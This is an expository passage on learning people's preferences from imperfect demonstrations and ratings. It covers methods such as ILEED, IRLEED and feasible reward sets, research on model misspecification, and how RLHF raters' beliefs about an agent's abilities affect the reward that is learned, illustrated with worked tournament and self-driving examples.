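ILEED treats unskilled behaviour as random, but unskilled people often make similar mistakes. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) assume that every demonstrator mixes the same two behaviours, one optimal and one inferior. A demonstrator's expertise is the share of their actions that come from the optimal behaviour. The system learns to predict who took each action, and uses the differences between people to sort the actions into the two behaviours.

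The sorting doesn't determine which kind is good, so the estimates sometimes come out inverted, and someone who acts well 90% of the time gets a score of 10%. This is a practical case of Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation, in which a person wants the opposite of what she seems to want. Pan and colleagues solve it by asking an expert to check five of the labels, though a single check worked about as well.

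Their method relies on demonstrators differing widely in expertise. When the true expertise of six simulated demonstrators ranged from 10% to 90%, the errors in the estimates stayed below 0.4 percentage points. When it ranged only from 5% to 15%, the errors rose to between 3 and 13 points, in some tasks as large as the expertise being estimated. The method mostly overestimated these weak demonstrators' expertise, although further training corrected many of its wrong labels.

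### Separating a skewed goal from careless choices

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, extend ILEED to learn a reward function. Their method, IRLEED, allows a demonstrator to fall short in two ways. She may choose carelessly, which β describes, or she may pursue a distorted version of the true reward. Demonstrator i acts as if the reward were

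perceived reward = r + ε_i

where r is the true reward, shared by everyone, and ε_i is her personal bias. Her choices follow the noisily rational model with her own β_i. If r and ε_i are weighted sums of features, such as the time spent in each part of a map, the estimation repeats these steps:

1. For each person, predict how someone with the current r, ε_i and β_i would behave.
2. Subtract the predicted feature totals from the observed ones, and call the difference gap_i.
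3. Adjust the person's bias in proportion to β_i × gap_i.
4. Adjust the shared reward in proportion to the sum of β_i × gap_i over all people, so that consistent people count for more.
5. Raise β_i if the person earned more perceived reward than the model predicted, and lower it if she earned less.

The solution isn't unique, because the data would fit just as well if the shared reward were zero and each person's bias contained everything they want. Beliaev and Pedarsani prevent this by penalising large biases, which pushes whatever the demonstrators have in common into the shared reward.

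This assumes that people's differences from the group are mistakes. If Peter demonstrates alongside people who don't mind competing, IRLEED will treat his dislike of competing as an error. If a hard test makes everyone underrate their chances, IRLEED will treat their shared reluctance to compete as part of the true reward.

The first experiments used small grids, with five simulated demonstrators for each dataset and 121 combinations of bias and carelessness. IRLEED learned behaviour that earned 30.3% more reward on average than the behaviour learned by standard inverse reinforcement learning. The advantage was largest when demonstrators consistently pursued a distorted goal, which a model with only β can't represent.

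In Lunar Lander, the researchers used recorded demonstrations to train IRLEED, the standard method they had built it on, and ILEED. The table shows each method's score as a percentage of the best demonstrator's.

| Simulated demonstrators | ILEED | Standard method | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased and careless | 84% | 81% | 134% |
| Careless only | 106% | 105% | 118% |
| Biased only | 85% | 99% | 114% |
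| Neither | 101% | 99% | 98% |

IRLEED could outperform every demonstrator because different people had different biases, which it could separate from what they shared.

The experiment with human data combined recordings of people and of a trained program playing two Atari games. In Space Invaders, IRLEED scored 910 points, compared with 755 for the standard method and 802 for ILEED. In Qbert, it scored 9,336, compared with 8,182 for the standard method and 5,511 for ILEED. The people played better than the program, averaging 1,801 points to its 1,285 in Space Invaders and 17,340 to its 14,760 in Qbert. But their recordings were hard to learn from because they came from browser screenshots, with different colours and timing from the simulator's. The experiment therefore shows that IRLEED can use mismatched data, but not that it can measure a human player's skill.

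Beliaev and Pedarsani checked the accuracy of the inferred reward only in the grids. They offer no guarantee that IRLEED recovers a better reward than the standard method does.

### Bounds instead of a model of mistakes

An older approach avoids estimating skill by asking which demonstrations are better. A method called T-REX, from 2019, takes ranked demonstrations and looks for a reward that explains the ranking:

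probability that B ranks above A = exp(reward of B) / [exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B)]

A reward learned from ranked demonstrations can favour behaviour better than any of them. D-REX, from 2020, generates its own rankings by imitating the demonstrator with increasing amounts of noise and assuming that noisier behaviour is worse. Rankings are less useful when two people are equally good at different things, because neither ranks above the other.

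Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace both rankings and probability models with a limit on how badly each person does. For every demonstrator k, the observer declares a bound ε_k (unrelated to IRLEED's bias) and keeps each reward function under which

best achievable reward − reward of demonstrator k ≤ ε_k

The rewards that satisfy this for every demonstrator form the *feasible reward set*.

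The tournament shows how this works. At a true chance of 40%, entering is worth 3 euros more than the piece rate, minus the person's distaste for competing, x. Refusing therefore costs her 3 − x euros, or nothing if x is more than 3, so her refusal implies

x ≥ 3 − ε

A bound of zero means the choice was optimal, which implies a distaste of at least 3 euros. With a bound of 3, any distaste from zero upwards is possible, including both Ruth's and Peter's. A bound of 1 would wrongly exclude Ruth, because her refusal costs her 3 euros.

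A second observation can put an upper limit on her distaste, x. Suppose she enters a tournament with a prize of 30 euros, and the observer allows that this choice cost her up to 1 euro. Entering is now worth 12 − x euros, against 5 for the piece rate, so x can be at most 8. If the observer also allows that her earlier refusal cost her up to 3 euros, the two choices together put x between 0 and 8 euros. Kim and colleagues combine the behaviour of different people in the same way, assuming that those people share one reward.

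Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set. It removes something exactly when the set still contains a reward under which the newcomer would do worse than her bound allows. The paper also proves two results about how closely the set matches the rewards that make the truly best behaviour optimal:

- The match is close if some demonstrator, or some mixture of them, behaves almost optimally and has a small bound.
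- It can also be close when nobody is near-optimal. Every badly wrong reward must then conflict with at least one demonstrator's bound, and that bound must be tight, meaning only slightly larger than the person's real shortfall.

Both results require bounds that never exclude the truth. The second is more useful for learning from ordinary people, but it also requires the observer to know almost exactly how badly some of them perform.

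Bounds also stop a skilled minority from being outvoted. Suppose one person picks the better of two options 99% of the time, and 27 others always pick the worse one. If we give the skilled person a β of 10 and the others a β of 1, and fit one reward to all their choices, the argument in Kim and colleagues' proof shows that the fitted reward makes the worse option look better by at least half of the largest difference the model allows. In the feasible-set method, the skilled person's tight bound rules this reward out, while the loose bounds on the others exclude nothing. Kim and colleagues' proof covers only values of β fixed in advance, but estimating β from the choices wouldn't help here, because the 27 agree with each other and would look like the experts.

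In a simulated test, demonstrators crossed a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals that worked as short cuts, but each demonstrator knew about only one portal. Under the reward learned from one demonstrator, the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal by 0.389. With 20 demonstrators, the shortfall was 0.043. For the comparison method, which fitted a noisily rational model, the shortfall dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550. A similar test used a small language model and five simulated demonstrators who could each use one arithmetic tool. The learned reward was higher for the correct answer than for a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five.

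A demonstrator who doesn't know about a portal plans as though it led nowhere, and so acts on a false belief about what an action would achieve. The method worked without modelling that belief because every portal had at least one demonstrator who knew about it. If all the demonstrators had believed that the same portal led nowhere, none of them would have shown what it was useful for.

The bounds are the method's weak point. When they are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking performance on separate data, which requires an independent way to measure success. Stated beliefs could sometimes supply a bound instead. If an observer is confident that Ruth misjudges her chance by no more than 20 percentage points, then with a prize of 20 euros her mistake can't cost her more than 4 euros.

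Even with good bounds, many rewards remain possible, including one that values everything equally. Kim and colleagues assume that some policy, such as acting at random, is much worse than the demonstrators, and choose the reward that most favours the demonstrators over that policy.

### The able person who aims low

Suppose Ruth can choose between an easy puzzle, which she always solves, and a hard one. Solving the easy puzzle is worth 5 euros to her, and solving the hard one is worth 20. She would solve the hard puzzle 60% of the time but thinks her chance is 20%, so she values an attempt at 4 euros when its true expected value is 12. If her β is 3 per euro, she chooses the easy puzzle 95% of the time.

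An observer who knows her true chance, the value of the easy puzzle and her β will conclude that solving the hard one is worth only 6.67 euros to her, so she looks like a competent person with a modest goal. Assuming a different positive β would still give a value below 8.33 euros, because carelessness can never make someone choose the worse option more than half the time. If the observer knew that the hard puzzle was worth 20 euros to her, the best-fitting β would be zero, and the model would predict that she chooses at random, even though her choices are very consistent.

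Letting β vary by state doesn't change this, since the same limit applies in the state where Ruth picks a puzzle. ILEED has the same limitation, because mixing expert behaviour with random behaviour never makes the expert's second choice more likely than the first. D-REX would also go wrong, because adding noise to Ruth's behaviour makes her worse at easy puzzles, so it would learn a reward for solving easy puzzles flawlessly.

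Pan and colleagues' model can represent her choice if other people share her habit of avoiding hard puzzles, because the model doesn't require inferior behaviour to be random. But it would show only that she often acts suboptimally, not why she does.

IRLEED can represent Ruth with a bias of −13.33 euros on solving the hard puzzle. If the other demonstrators attempt hard puzzles and want what she wants, the shared reward may match her preferences. But IRLEED would give the same bias to someone who knows his chances and values solving the hard puzzle at only 6.67 euros. Only Ruth would switch to the hard puzzle if told the true odds, whereas IRLEED predicts that neither would.

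The feasible-set method keeps Ruth's true preferences if the bound is at least 7 euros, which is what her choice costs her. It also keeps the modest goal, so it avoids a wrong conclusion but doesn't determine which explanation is right. Of the models discussed so far, only the one with separate internal dynamics can represent the actual explanation, which is that she thinks her chance is 20%.

The opposite mistake happens with overconfident people. Someone who has a 10% chance of solving the hard puzzle but thinks it is 40% will usually attempt it, since her expected payoff looks like 8 euros, which is more than 5. A model with only a skill parameter will infer that solving it must be worth more than 50 euros to her.

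## What a wrong model of the demonstrator costs

When an observer assumes the wrong ability belief, the size of the resulting error depends on what they want to estimate. If they want to know how much Ruth dislikes competing, their estimate is too high by

(assumed chance − believed chance) × prize

With a prize of 20 euros, each percentage point by which the observer overestimates Ruth's belief about her chance adds 20 cents to the distaste they infer. If they assume 40% when she believes 20%, they infer 4 euros of distaste that she doesn't feel. To infer what success is worth to someone, the observer has to divide what she would pay for an attempt by the chance she thinks she has. When that chance is small, a small error in it changes the result a lot. Suppose a person would pay 1 euro for an attempt that she thinks has a 1% chance of success. Success is then worth 100 euros to her, but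 an observer who assumes a 2% chance will conclude that it is worth 50.

Any model of the demonstrator will contain some error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. So it matters whether a nearly correct model of a person leads to nearly correct conclusions about what they want.

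### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reported one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They measured the model's error by its *divergence* from the demonstrator, which is zero when the model gives every action the right probability, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

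The discouraging result applies when people choose from a continuous range, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of demonstrations, Hong and colleagues can construct a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, yet whose inferred reward is badly wrong. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She wants low numbers, but hugely overvalues an interval next to 1 that is so narrow she hardly ever picks from it. The model therefore predicts her choices well overall. But if the observer's only data point comes from that interval, they will conclude that she wants high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the actions the observer happens to see.

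The encouraging result is a limit on the error:

average squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

Here c measures how quickly the fit to the data worsens as the observer moves away from the best-fitting reward. The result requires c to be greater than zero, which roughly means that preferences don't reverse twice. As chocolate becomes more rewarding, someone may switch from vanilla to chocolate, but not back again. This condition can fail even in simple problems, such as a nine-square grid described by Hong and colleagues, where going up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They also assume that only one reward fits the data, which excludes the scaling problem.

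The limit is most useful when the model is already good. Take the tournament with β at 1 per euro, and suppose the observer considers distastes for competing from 0 to 6 euros. If a contestant with no distaste thinks her chance is 38% and the observer assumes 40%, the observer will infer a distaste of 40 cents, and the limit on the error is 45 cents. For Ruth, who thinks her chance is 20%, the error is 4 euros and the limit is more than 8, which is larger than the whole range considered.

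For false beliefs about dynamics, Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence is at most the largest error in the believed probabilities times

2 × number of actions × largest reward / (1 − γ)²

In the paper's grid experiment, with five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, this multiplier is 75,000. The formula guarantees that the error disappears as the assumed beliefs approach the true ones, but an observer can't use it to judge how close they need to be.

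The experiments were more reassuring. In three grids, simulated demonstrators could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth 3. Their moves went astray 30% of the time, but they underestimated this rate, so they headed for the goal too readily. The observer assumed they knew the true odds. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew with the divergence, but less than proportionally. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, where the observer inferred the landing pad's location from simulated players who misjudged the power of their thrusters.

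Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them as a group. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity, and crashed before reaching pads that were off to one side. The researchers then treated the program as the demonstrator and tried a series of models of it, each mixing near-optimal play with the program's own play. The more closely a model resembled the program, the more accurately they could use it to infer where the pad was.

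This is a favourable test, because each model was closer to the truth than the last in every respect. A researcher improving a real model may correct one bias and leave another in place. In the tournament, the effects of Ruth's low confidence and a liking for competition could partly cancel out, and correcting only the assumed confidence would then make the predictions worse.

### When tiny errors become large

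*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* identifies exactly which errors the standard models tolerate. If only β is wrong, the noisily rational model still ranks all policies correctly. If the observer needs only the best policy, the model also works for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. This excludes Ruth from the previous section, who usually chose the easy puzzle when the hard one was the better choice. A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates no errors, and none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics.

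A wrong β is harmless when it only multiplies the whole reward by a constant, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also notes. It causes errors when the observer has fixed part of the reward in advance. In the tournament, the prize is worth 20 euros whatever β is. Peter enters 27% of the time, which implies a distaste of 3 + 1/β euros. An observer who assumes a β of 0.5 instead of 1 will infer a distaste of 5 euros instead of 4.

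The 2022 paper presumed, but did not show, that nearly correct dynamics would lead to a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. An observer using a standard model cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, however small the error in the dynamics.

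A contestant who thinks she has a 20% chance of winning shows how this can happen. Suppose entering is worth 4 euros to her, and the observer makes no assumptions about what winning and losing are worth. The following accounts all fit her behaviour:

| Worth of winning | Worth of losing | Value of entering at 20% | Value of entering at 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 euros | 0 euros | 4 euros | 4.20 euros |
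| 100 euros | −20 euros | 4 euros | 5.20 euros |
| 2,000 euros | −495 euros | 4 euros | 28.95 euros |

If her true chance is 21% and the last row describes what she wants, entering is worth about 29 euros to her. An observer who assumes she knows her true chance will think entering is worth 4 euros. The error is one percentage point times the difference in value to her between winning and losing, and her behaviour doesn't limit that difference. If the observer knew the difference was at most 20 euros, the error could be no more than 20 cents.

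This largely explains why the two teams reached such different conclusions. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, and a single bad case breaks their guarantee. They acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward remains among them. Hong and colleagues restrict the rewards to a few parameters from the start. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because a reward function and its opposite are close together if both are near zero. Hong and colleagues' optimistic result is a better guide to a laboratory tournament, where the experimenter sets the stakes, than to a system that must learn what people want in general.

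*Inferring Transferable Rewards* (2026) proves a more positive result for experts who act on a slightly wrong reward. Its error bounds still hold under new dynamics if the same wrong reward explains the expert's behaviour under all the dynamics the observer tries. A false belief about ability can violate this condition. As an earlier section showed, if Ruth doesn't believe coaching helps, the distaste an observer infers from her refusals grows with the coaching.

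### Why a biased person can reveal more

An observer who knows about a bias can sometimes learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. Suppose someone can take a sure 5 euros or attempt a puzzle that she has a 10% chance of solving. The observer wants to know whether solving it is worth 20 or 40 euros to her. If she knows her true chance, an attempt is worth 2 or 4 euros to her, so she takes the sure payment in either case and the observer learns nothing. If she thinks her chance is 20%, an attempt seems worth 4 or 8 euros, so she tries only if solving the puzzle is worth 40. An observer who knows about her overconfidence can then infer from her choice which value is correct.

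The bias helps here only because of the values the observer is considering. If solving the puzzle were worth either 40 or 60 euros, the rational person's choice would reveal which, while the overconfident person would attempt it in both cases.

Chan and colleagues tested this on 20 small, randomly generated decision problems with 64 possible rewards. They simulated people with different biases and gave the observer the correct model of each. For every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses, inference was more accurate at some strength of the bias than it was for a rational person. With the longest demonstrations, inference was most accurate for people who were strongly optimistic about outcomes.

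They also simulated a driver who had one of four reward functions and planned a limited number of steps ahead.

| Steps planned ahead | Typical probability the observer gave the true reward | Similarity of inferred and true reward (1 = same direction) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

The probabilities are geometric means, and the two columns come from different methods of inference. With four possible rewards, 25% is no better than guessing. The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars regardless of what she wanted. The more short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their behaviour showed how much they cared.

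All of this depends on the observer having the right model. An observer who treated biased people as noisily rational could do worse than one who ignored their behaviour and kept the initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may go to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to consider a larger one farther away. The observer then concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger.

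In many cases, the observer only needed to know the type of bias, not its strength. For beliefs about ability, even the type may be hard to establish, since the same person may overrate her chances on one task and underrate them on the next. The evidence also comes entirely from simulations. Chan and colleagues used them because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so they could not have checked what the observer inferred.

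### Demonstrators who are still learning

A person's beliefs may also change while the observer is watching. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example with two buttons. One usually produces an apple and the other a banana, but sometimes the results are swapped. An experienced person who prefers apples presses the apple button more often. If swaps happen half the time, the buttons make no difference, so she presses them at random and her choices don't show which fruit she prefers.

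A beginner doesn't know what the buttons do. The observer learns nothing about her preferences from her first press, but her second depends on what she got. If she gets an apple, she probably prefers apples if she tends to press the same button again, and bananas if she tends to switch. This works however often the results are swapped, because the observer learns from how she reacts to a result. When swaps are rare, though, the observer learns more from the experienced person.

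Giles and Chan found a similar trade-off in a grid with 25 possible rewards. Simulated learners revealed more about the reward than experienced demonstrators when both chose carelessly, and less when both chose carefully. An observer that wrongly treated a learner as experienced gave the true reward a probability of 4% at the start and barely more after 181 demonstrations. The early demonstrations misled the observer most, which supports the common approach of letting people practise before recording them. As in Chan and colleagues' experiments, a roughly correct model was usually enough. An observer that allowed for learning generally did well even when it was wrong about the details of how the person learned.

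The simulated learners updated their estimates by averaging their results. Real people often give too little weight to feedback about their ability, or respond more to good news than bad. An observer who expected Ruth to learn from defeats at the normal rate might conclude from her slow reaction that she does not mind losing.

### Good predictions from a wrong preference

Checking how well a model predicts behaviour can fail to reveal that the model is wrong. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she simply enjoys boring work predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model that includes her goal could be right every day, but a few small mistakes about how she pursues it would make it less accurate than the wrong model. An observer who selects models by accuracy would then conclude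 that she enjoys boring work.

The models' predictions differ when conditions change. If she discovers a short cut to her goal, the first model predicts that she will carry on with the boring work. For the same reason, a model that attributes a 4-euro distaste for competing to Ruth predicts her refusals perfectly until she learns her true chance of winning.

More data of the same kind can strengthen the wrong conclusion. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a procrastinator called Alice, who had nine days to finish a tedious task and did it on the last day. After she had waited six days, a model that assumed near-optimal choices assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. Once she finished it, the model treated her whole pattern of behaviour as random, and its estimate returned to roughly where it began. A model that allowed for procrastination never assigned a high probability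 to her not caring.

Testing a model in new conditions would expose many such errors, but not all of them. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is convinced that he would relapse whatever he did. A model in which Bob values smoking would predict his behaviour correctly in a wide range of situations, including the one with the treatment. To reject that model, an observer needs other evidence about what Bob wants, or an assumption about which of his choices reflect his preferences. Steinhardt and Evans mention a proposal to rely on the choices people make after long reflection, expert advice or a trial period.

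### When the system is more able than the person

Steinhardt and Evans are particularly concerned with AI systems that would act on inferred values with far more power than any human. Greater ability magnifies errors about what people want. Take the overconfident person from the end of the previous section, who has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle worth 20 euros to her but values an attempt at 8 euros, because she thinks her chance is 40%. An observer who assumes that she knows her true chance divides 8 by 10% and concludes that a solution is worth 80 euros to her. A system that acts on this estimate will overvalue its own attempts:

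| System's chance of solving the puzzle | Estimated value of an attempt | True value of an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 euros | 2 euros |
| 50% | 40 euros | 10 euros |
| 100% | 80 euros | 20 euros |

If the system is only as good at the puzzle as the person, it would waste at most 6 euros of her money on an attempt. If it can always solve the puzzle, it might spend nearly 80 euros on something worth 20 euros to her.

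Underconfidence has the opposite effect. In the previous section, the observer concluded that solving the hard puzzle was worth only 6.67 euros to Ruth, when it was worth 20. A system that relied on this estimate would decide not to solve the puzzle for 10 euros, even with success guaranteed, although Ruth would gladly pay that much.

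## When people rate an AI agent: beliefs about what the agent can do

A system can learn what people want by acting and having them rate the results, instead of watching what they do. Ruth's doubts about her own arithmetic don't affect which of two robots she thinks cleaned the kitchen better, but her beliefs about the robots' abilities can. Raters often see only part of what an agent does, and how good that part looks depends on what they expect to happen next. Their expectations include an *agent capability belief*, an estimate of how well the agent will act. A rating therefore reflects both what the rater wants and what she thinks the agent can do.

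The usual way to learn from such judgments is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of behaviours, such as two video clips of a robot or two answers from a chatbot. A program fits a reward function to their comparisons, and ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the agent to maximise that reward. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude among the systems trained with RLHF or a close variant.

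### Two raters who reject the same road

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) proposes that raters' beliefs about an agent's capabilities influence the preferences they report. For example, whether an agent should take a road along a cliff depends on how well it drives, so a rater's judgment of that choice depends on how well she thinks it drives.

This brings back the problem of Ruth and Peter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a self-driving car can go home by a cliff road or an inland road. The cliff road saves time worth 6 euros to each of them, but the car has a 1% chance of hitting the barrier, which would mean 100 euros in repairs. Ruth doesn't mind heights but thinks the chance is 10%. Peter knows it is 1%, but he would pay 9 euros to avoid the height.

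| Cliff road compared with inland road | Ruth | Peter |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 6 euros | 6 euros |
| Expected repairs | −10 euros | −1 euro |
| Distaste for heights | none | −9 euros |
| Total | −4 euros | −4 euros |

Ruth and Peter each compare two clips, one for each road, and both clips end just after the car has turned. Under the noisily rational model with β at 1 per euro, each would prefer the cliff clip only about 2% of the time. If someone told them the true chance of hitting the barrier, Ruth would favour the cliff road by 5 euros and Peter would still reject it.

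### Three models of a comparison

To infer a person's reward function from her ratings, a program needs a *preference model*, a rule for how her reward function produces her comparisons. Most preference models give each clip a score and apply the noisily rational model to the scores, so the person is more likely to prefer the clip with the higher score. They differ in how they calculate the score.

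- **Summed reward**, also called partial return: Σ r(s, a)
- **Regret against optimal action**: −Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]
- **Advantage under the imagined policy**: Σ [Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)]

Each sum runs over the steps in the clip. The summed-reward model includes only the rewards received during the clip. In the regret model, V\* is the value of a state to an agent that acts perfectly from then on, and Q\* is the value of taking a particular action and acting perfectly afterwards. The difference is the value lost by taking that action. Dandekar's model replaces the perfect agent with π, the policy that the rater imagines the agent following. If she imagines a perfect agent, Dandekar's model and the regret model are equivalent.

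Suppose the program is given the value of time and repairs and has to estimate how much each rater dislikes heights. Any distaste begins at the turn, within the clip, while the time saved and any repairs come later. A perfect driver would never hit the barrier, so it would not need those repairs.

| What the program assumes | Distaste inferred for Ruth (truly 0) | Distaste inferred for Peter (truly 9) |
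|---|---|---|
| Raters add up the reward in the clip | 4 euros | 4 euros |
| Raters imagine a perfect driver | 10 euros | 10 euros |
| Raters know the true 1% chance | 9 euros | 9 euros |
| Each rater has her or his own belief | 0 euros | 9 euros |

Only the last row is right about both, and it requires the program to have information about what each of them believes. Information about how well the car really drives isn't enough, because Ruth doesn't have it.

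### Evidence that raters look ahead

Most early work on RLHF assumed that people prefer whichever behaviour has the higher summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that this misdescribes people. In one of their examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another avoids a crash but gets scraped. The scrape lowers the second car's reward, and the first car hasn't been penalised yet, so the summed-reward model favours the car that is about to crash.

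Comparisons based on summed reward can also fail to determine the goal. Suppose an agent loses a point for every step it takes to reach a goal. If all the clips are equally long, adding two points to every step doesn't change how any two clips compare, but the agent now gains a point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on regret, given unlimited data on every pair of clips, always determine which policies are optimal.

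They then tested the models on people. Participants learned to steer a delivery van around a grid, where it could collect coins, run into roadblocks or hit a sheep, and every event had a stated dollar value. The final data contained 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants. The summed-reward model typically assigned a probability of 54% to a participant's actual answer and the regret model 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. When data were scarce, rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With more data, both models did so every time.

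This is decent evidence that raters consider where a clip is heading, although neither model predicted individual answers well. It is little help in judging whether raters imagine a perfect agent or a fallible one. The van always moved as instructed, and participants had driven it themselves, so they had little reason to doubt what it could do. Because the researchers had told participants what to value, they could compare preference models without inferring the reward.

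The regret model assumes that raters recognise the best action when they see it. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true when people have less expertise. They deliberately made the delivery task hard enough that participants often wouldn't know the best route.

### Dandekar's theory and experiments

If beliefs affect ratings, we can ask which beliefs would be best for raters to hold. Dandekar's answer is that they should match what the agent can do. The theory bounds how much a mismatch between raters' beliefs and the ideal ones can worsen the trained agent's behaviour. Even a small error about the agent could matter a great deal in a long task. If it costs up to δ at every step, and γ is the discount factor, then

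total loss ≤ δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.99, a δ of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 10, although the actual loss may be smaller.

In synthetic experiments, Dandekar found that assuming a perfect agent is often suboptimal for raters. Realistic beliefs should help least when the agent is close to perfect, because they then nearly match the assumption of perfection.

Dandekar also studied people and found that their beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly affected their preferences, and that simple interventions could change those beliefs. However, a statistically significant effect can be small, and an intervention might also change what people want. For example, if hearing about unsafe driving made raters care more about safety, part of the change in their ratings would come from this new concern rather than from their beliefs about the agent.

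### Clips that end in the same place

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a way to learn the reward without knowing or correcting the rater's beliefs. They score a clip by its *bootstrapped return*:

score = Σ r(s, a) + V(final state)

V is the rater's estimate of how much reward will follow the clip, and it may be wrong. The program estimates r and V together from the comparisons. In chess, for example, someone who cares only about winning may prefer a clip in which her side captures the queen. Under this model, the program can attribute that preference to V, as a belief that capturing the queen helps her side win, and assign reward only to winning.

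Their *alignment theorem* gives conditions under which this works. Some reward function must describe what the rater wants, and she must prefer one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines after it. She must also imagine the future the same way after every clip, and expect the clip's effects to fade in the long run. If these conditions hold, any reward function that explains her comparisons through the bootstrapped return ranks complete futures as she does, even if the future she imagines is impossible.

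A simulation illustrated this with two raters who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 25-square grid. One understood the grid. The other thought the robot could leave through one wall and reappear on the opposite side, so she valued the other corners highly. The program recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares.

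Learning was slower when the raters' estimates of the future, V, were large compared with the rewards in the clip. But if two clips end in the same state, V is the same for both and cancels out. Marklund and Van Roy found that using only such pairs made learning faster.

For the car, this means showing Ruth and Peter complete trips. Both clips now end at home without an accident, so neither person has to consider what the car might do next. Ruth sees a trip that saved her 6 euros' worth of time, and she prefers the cliff road. Peter sees the same time saving but also discomfort that he would pay 9 euros to avoid, so he still prefers the inland road. The program can distinguish their preferences without learning what either believes about the car. It would need other clips to learn how bad hitting the barrier is, and could then use the true 1% probability to choose a road.

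This works only if Ruth judges the trip by its outcome. She might instead think the car gambled recklessly and got lucky. Knox and colleagues point out that people can judge either a decision or its result. For example, we can call buying a lottery ticket a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Marklund and Van Roy show that the bootstrapped model can also learn the wrong reward if raters score decisions using false beliefs about the environment.

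Ruth might also learn about the car from the clip. If the car swerves before reaching a straight stretch of road, she may expect it to drive worse afterwards than if it had reached the same place smoothly. V then depends on the whole clip, so it no longer cancels when the clips end in the same state. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to raters who revise their beliefs about the environment as they watch. Beliefs about an agent's skill seem especially likely to change this way.

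### Inferring what the rater believes about a robot

Another approach is to estimate the rater's beliefs explicitly. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors. It cleans every room except the living room, which has a hardwood floor. A user who doesn't know about the limitation gives it a low rating, and the robot may wrongly conclude that she dislikes how it cleaned the other rooms.

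Their method, GeReL, assumes that the user works out what the robot should do, given her own wishes and her beliefs about what its actions achieve. She then compares its behaviour with this ideal:

rating = highest possible rating × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Each p is the probability of the robot's action at that step under the policy she has in mind. If she expected two of the robot's three actions with 90% probability and the third with 10%, she rates the robot about 2.2 out of 5. The program searches for the combination of reward and beliefs that best explains her ratings. It doesn't need tasks whose goal is known, unlike Reddy and colleagues' method for learning people's beliefs about their own control of a game.

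In a simulated grid, raters were mistaken about which way the robot's four commands would move it. The table shows the distance between the inferred and true rewards, so lower is better.

| Method | Up and down reversed | All directions mixed up |
|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| Joint estimation adapted from Herman and colleagues | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| GeReL, assuming correct beliefs | 26.7 | 24.0 |
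| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 23.3 | 28.0 |

Gong and Zhang also asked people to rate a robot that fetched coffee. In the rain, it could either use an umbrella and risk spilling the coffee, or get wet. One group saw a wheeled robot and the other saw a humanoid perform the same seven demonstrations. After the researchers excluded careless participants, each group had 12 people.

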